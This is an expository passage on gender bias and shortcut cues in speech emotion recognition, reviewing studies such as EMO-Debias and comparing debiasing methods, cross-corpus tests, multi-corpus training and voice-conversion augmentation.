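Gender is easier to study than individual identity because many speakers share it and most corpora record it. *EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) deliberately made gender a misleading cue. In its training data from MSP-Podcast, men supplied most of the angry, disgusted, happy and neutral clips, and women most of the fearful, sad, surprised and contemptuous ones. The gender ratio ranged from 1:1 to 1:40. At 1:20, there were 3,357 angry clips by men and 167 by women. The test set kept its natural mix. The study did the same with CREMA-D.

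As the imbalance grew from 1:1 to 1:40, the typical difference in recall between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.10 to 0.31 on CREMA-D. Macro-F1 hardly reflected this widening gap, going from 0.41 to 0.42 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.68 to 0.64 on CREMA-D. The classifiers had evidently responded to the planted association between gender and anger. They may have used a male voice as a cue for anger, or they may have been trained on too few examples of angry women to recognise them.

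Lin and colleagues then compared 13 remedies at 1:20. The table shows five of them, applied to a classifier with a frozen WavLM encoder. The recall gap combines the differences in recall across emotions, while the output gap measures how unequally the classifier assigns labels to men and women.

| Method | Macro-F1, MSP-Podcast | Recall gap, MSP-Podcast | Output gap, MSP-Podcast | Macro-F1, CREMA-D | Recall gap, CREMA-D |
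|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Adversarial training | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Downsampling | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Group-adjusted robust optimisation | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Learning from failure | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

Adversarial training made the classifier assign each label almost equally often to men and women, but the difference in recall between them more than doubled. This fits the argument about correlated cues, because at a ratio of 1:20, someone who knew only the emotion could guess the speaker's gender correctly for 95% of the training clips, so hiding gender conflicts with recognising emotion. The team suggests a related cause, that removing gender disturbs the relationships between emotions that often occur together.

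Reweighting gives more influence to clips from the rarer gender within each emotion. A clip with emotion $c$ from a speaker of gender $g$ receives the weight $n_c/n_{c,g}$, where $n_c$ is the number of clips with that emotion and $n_{c,g}$ is the number of those from speakers of that gender. An angry clip by a woman then has a weight of 21.1, and one by a man has a weight of 1.05. Reweighting more than halved the recall gap on MSP-Podcast but lowered macro-F1 by six points. On CREMA-D, it barely lowered macro-F1.

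Downsampling discards clips until men and women are equally common in each emotion. On MSP-Podcast, this leaves 2,754 of about 29,000 training clips. The lower macro-F1 may result from having less than a tenth of the data, and there was no control with 2,754 clips at the original imbalance to test this.

Group-adjusted robust optimisation concentrates training on whichever gender currently has the higher loss, with extra weight for small groups. It improved results modestly with little downside. Learning from failure, which needs no gender labels, trains one model to pick up easy patterns, then trains a second model with more weight on the clips that the first gets wrong. It had little effect here.

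Developers who lack gender labels can infer them. Lin, Chou and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition*, repeated the reweighting experiment on CREMA-D. Reweighting by recorded gender reduced the recall gap from 0.28 to 0.17. Using gender predicted by software reduced it to 0.20, and using 16 automatically formed groups of similar voices instead of gender reduced it to 0.24. Macro-F1 fell by less than one point in each case.

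### Equal performance and shortcuts

A classifier can perform equally for men and women and still use shortcuts, because a smaller gender gap is evidence about one cue at most. In the same CREMA-D experiment, a program that answered at random had a recall gap of 0.06, smaller than that of any trained system, because it ignored the speech. A classifier that relied only on words could also have equal recall for men and women. A classifier without shortcuts could still do worse for men if raters disagreed more about men's emotions.

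Evidence that a model treats men and women similarly on one corpus may not hold on another. In *Is It Still Fair?*, Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025) trained models on MSP-Podcast and tested them on BIIC-Podcast, a similar corpus in Taiwanese Mandarin. They measured the difference between men and women in the share of clips labelled with each emotion. Averaged over four emotions, reweighting the source data cut this difference from 0.37 to 0.17 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.55 to 0.36 on BIIC-Podcast.

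Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that fairness achieved on the source corpus does not generalise. Their figures suggest that it partly does, though the difference on the new corpus was still about twice as large as on the source.

They then used adversarial training to hide gender in both corpora and added a loss that brings clips by speakers of the same gender closer together across corpora. This reduced the average difference on BIIC-Podcast to 0.23, compared with 0.39 for reweighting in the same set of runs. The method requires gender labels from the new corpus. UAR fell by 1.2 to 2.5 points, but this drop is hard to judge because the paper's overall scores are higher than its scores for either gender.

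A gender probe for angry speech was right only 35% to 36% of the time afterwards, but gender information may have remained. If men and women are equally common, reversing the probe's answers would make it right about 64% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected by chance.

### Training on several corpora

A rule that works only for one studio or one set of actors should be less useful when the training data come from several sources. Networks that Mi and colleagues trained on a single language averaged 59.5% UAR on an unseen language. Adding three more corpora to the training data raised the average to 73.2%, without adversarial training or any other special method.

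Most of these comparisons also added a lot of data, but one added only about 12%. A network trained on about 8,200 English clips from MELD scored 58.4% on Mandarin. With 986 German, French and Urdu clips added, it scored 71.1%. The small increase in data is unlikely to explain the 13-point gain by itself. The new clips may have made the network rely less on rules specific to MELD, or they may have helped because the German and French clips are acted, like the Mandarin ones.

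The choice of corpus can matter as much as the number. On the German test, a network trained on Mandarin alone scored 85.4%, and adding three corpora raised this only to 88.5%. Milner and colleagues also compared one training corpus with three, always testing on a corpus that the network had not seen. In ordinary accuracy, with chance at 16.7%, their results were:

| Test corpus | Best single training corpus | Three training corpora |
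|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE | 35% | 27% |
| RAVDESS | 27% | 20% |
| IEMOCAP | 47% | 51% |

Pooling corpora removed the need to guess which one would transfer best, but it did not reliably beat training on the best single corpus. These networks learned from scratch, whereas Mi and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained encoder, which may explain some of the difference.

Other favourable results come from tests on corpora in the training pool. According to *Building a Gender-Bias-Resistant Super Corpus as a Deep Learning Baseline* (2025), Braunschweiler and colleagues found in 2021 that pooling improved scores when the test corpus was in the pool. *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition* reports that adding CREMA-D made scores on IEMOCAP much less variable, and attributes this to less reliance on corpus-specific artefacts. But CREMA-D nearly doubled the training data, which could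 have steadied the scores without changing the cues the model used.

### Converted voices and altered clips

Voice conversion can break the link between speaker and emotion without discarding any speech. *CO-VADA* divides the clips of each emotion into those that reinforce a suspected bias and those that counter it. It then gives clips from the first group the voices of speakers from the second. If most angry clips come from men, for instance, the method could add angry clips with women's voices. The new clips weaken the link between male voices and anger only if the conversion preserves the anger.

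Another approach is to keep the words and change the emotion. *Textless and Non-Parallel Speech-to-Speech Emotion Style Transfer* (2025) describes a system that combined 100 neutral IEMOCAP clips with 50 emotional reference clips per class, producing 5,000 converted clips for each emotion. Because the same sentences occur with several emotions, the words become a less reliable cue. Adding the converted clips to the training data, after poor conversions were filtered out, improved emotion recognition on IEMOCAP by a relative 3.7%, and by 5.7% when only 100 original clips per class were available. The larger gain with less original data suggests that the amount of added data mattered. Both figures come from IEMOCAP, so they do not show better transfer to other corpora.

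Simpler augmentation changes a clip's speed, volume or frequency balance. Braunschweiler and colleagues improved accuracy by 4% with such changes, according to the same 2025 account. Randomly altering the frequency balance could make a microphone's sound less useful as a cue, but an overall gain in accuracy does not show whether it did.

Voice conversion would allow a properly controlled test. Researchers could introduce a link between speakers and emotions in the training data and confirm that a classifier uses it. They could then train one classifier on clips converted to other speakers' voices, and another on the same number of clips passed through the converter but output in the original voice. Both training sets would then have the same amount of speech and similar artefacts. If only the first classifier relied less on the speaker and did better on an unseen corpus, the improvement could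 be attributed to breaking the link.
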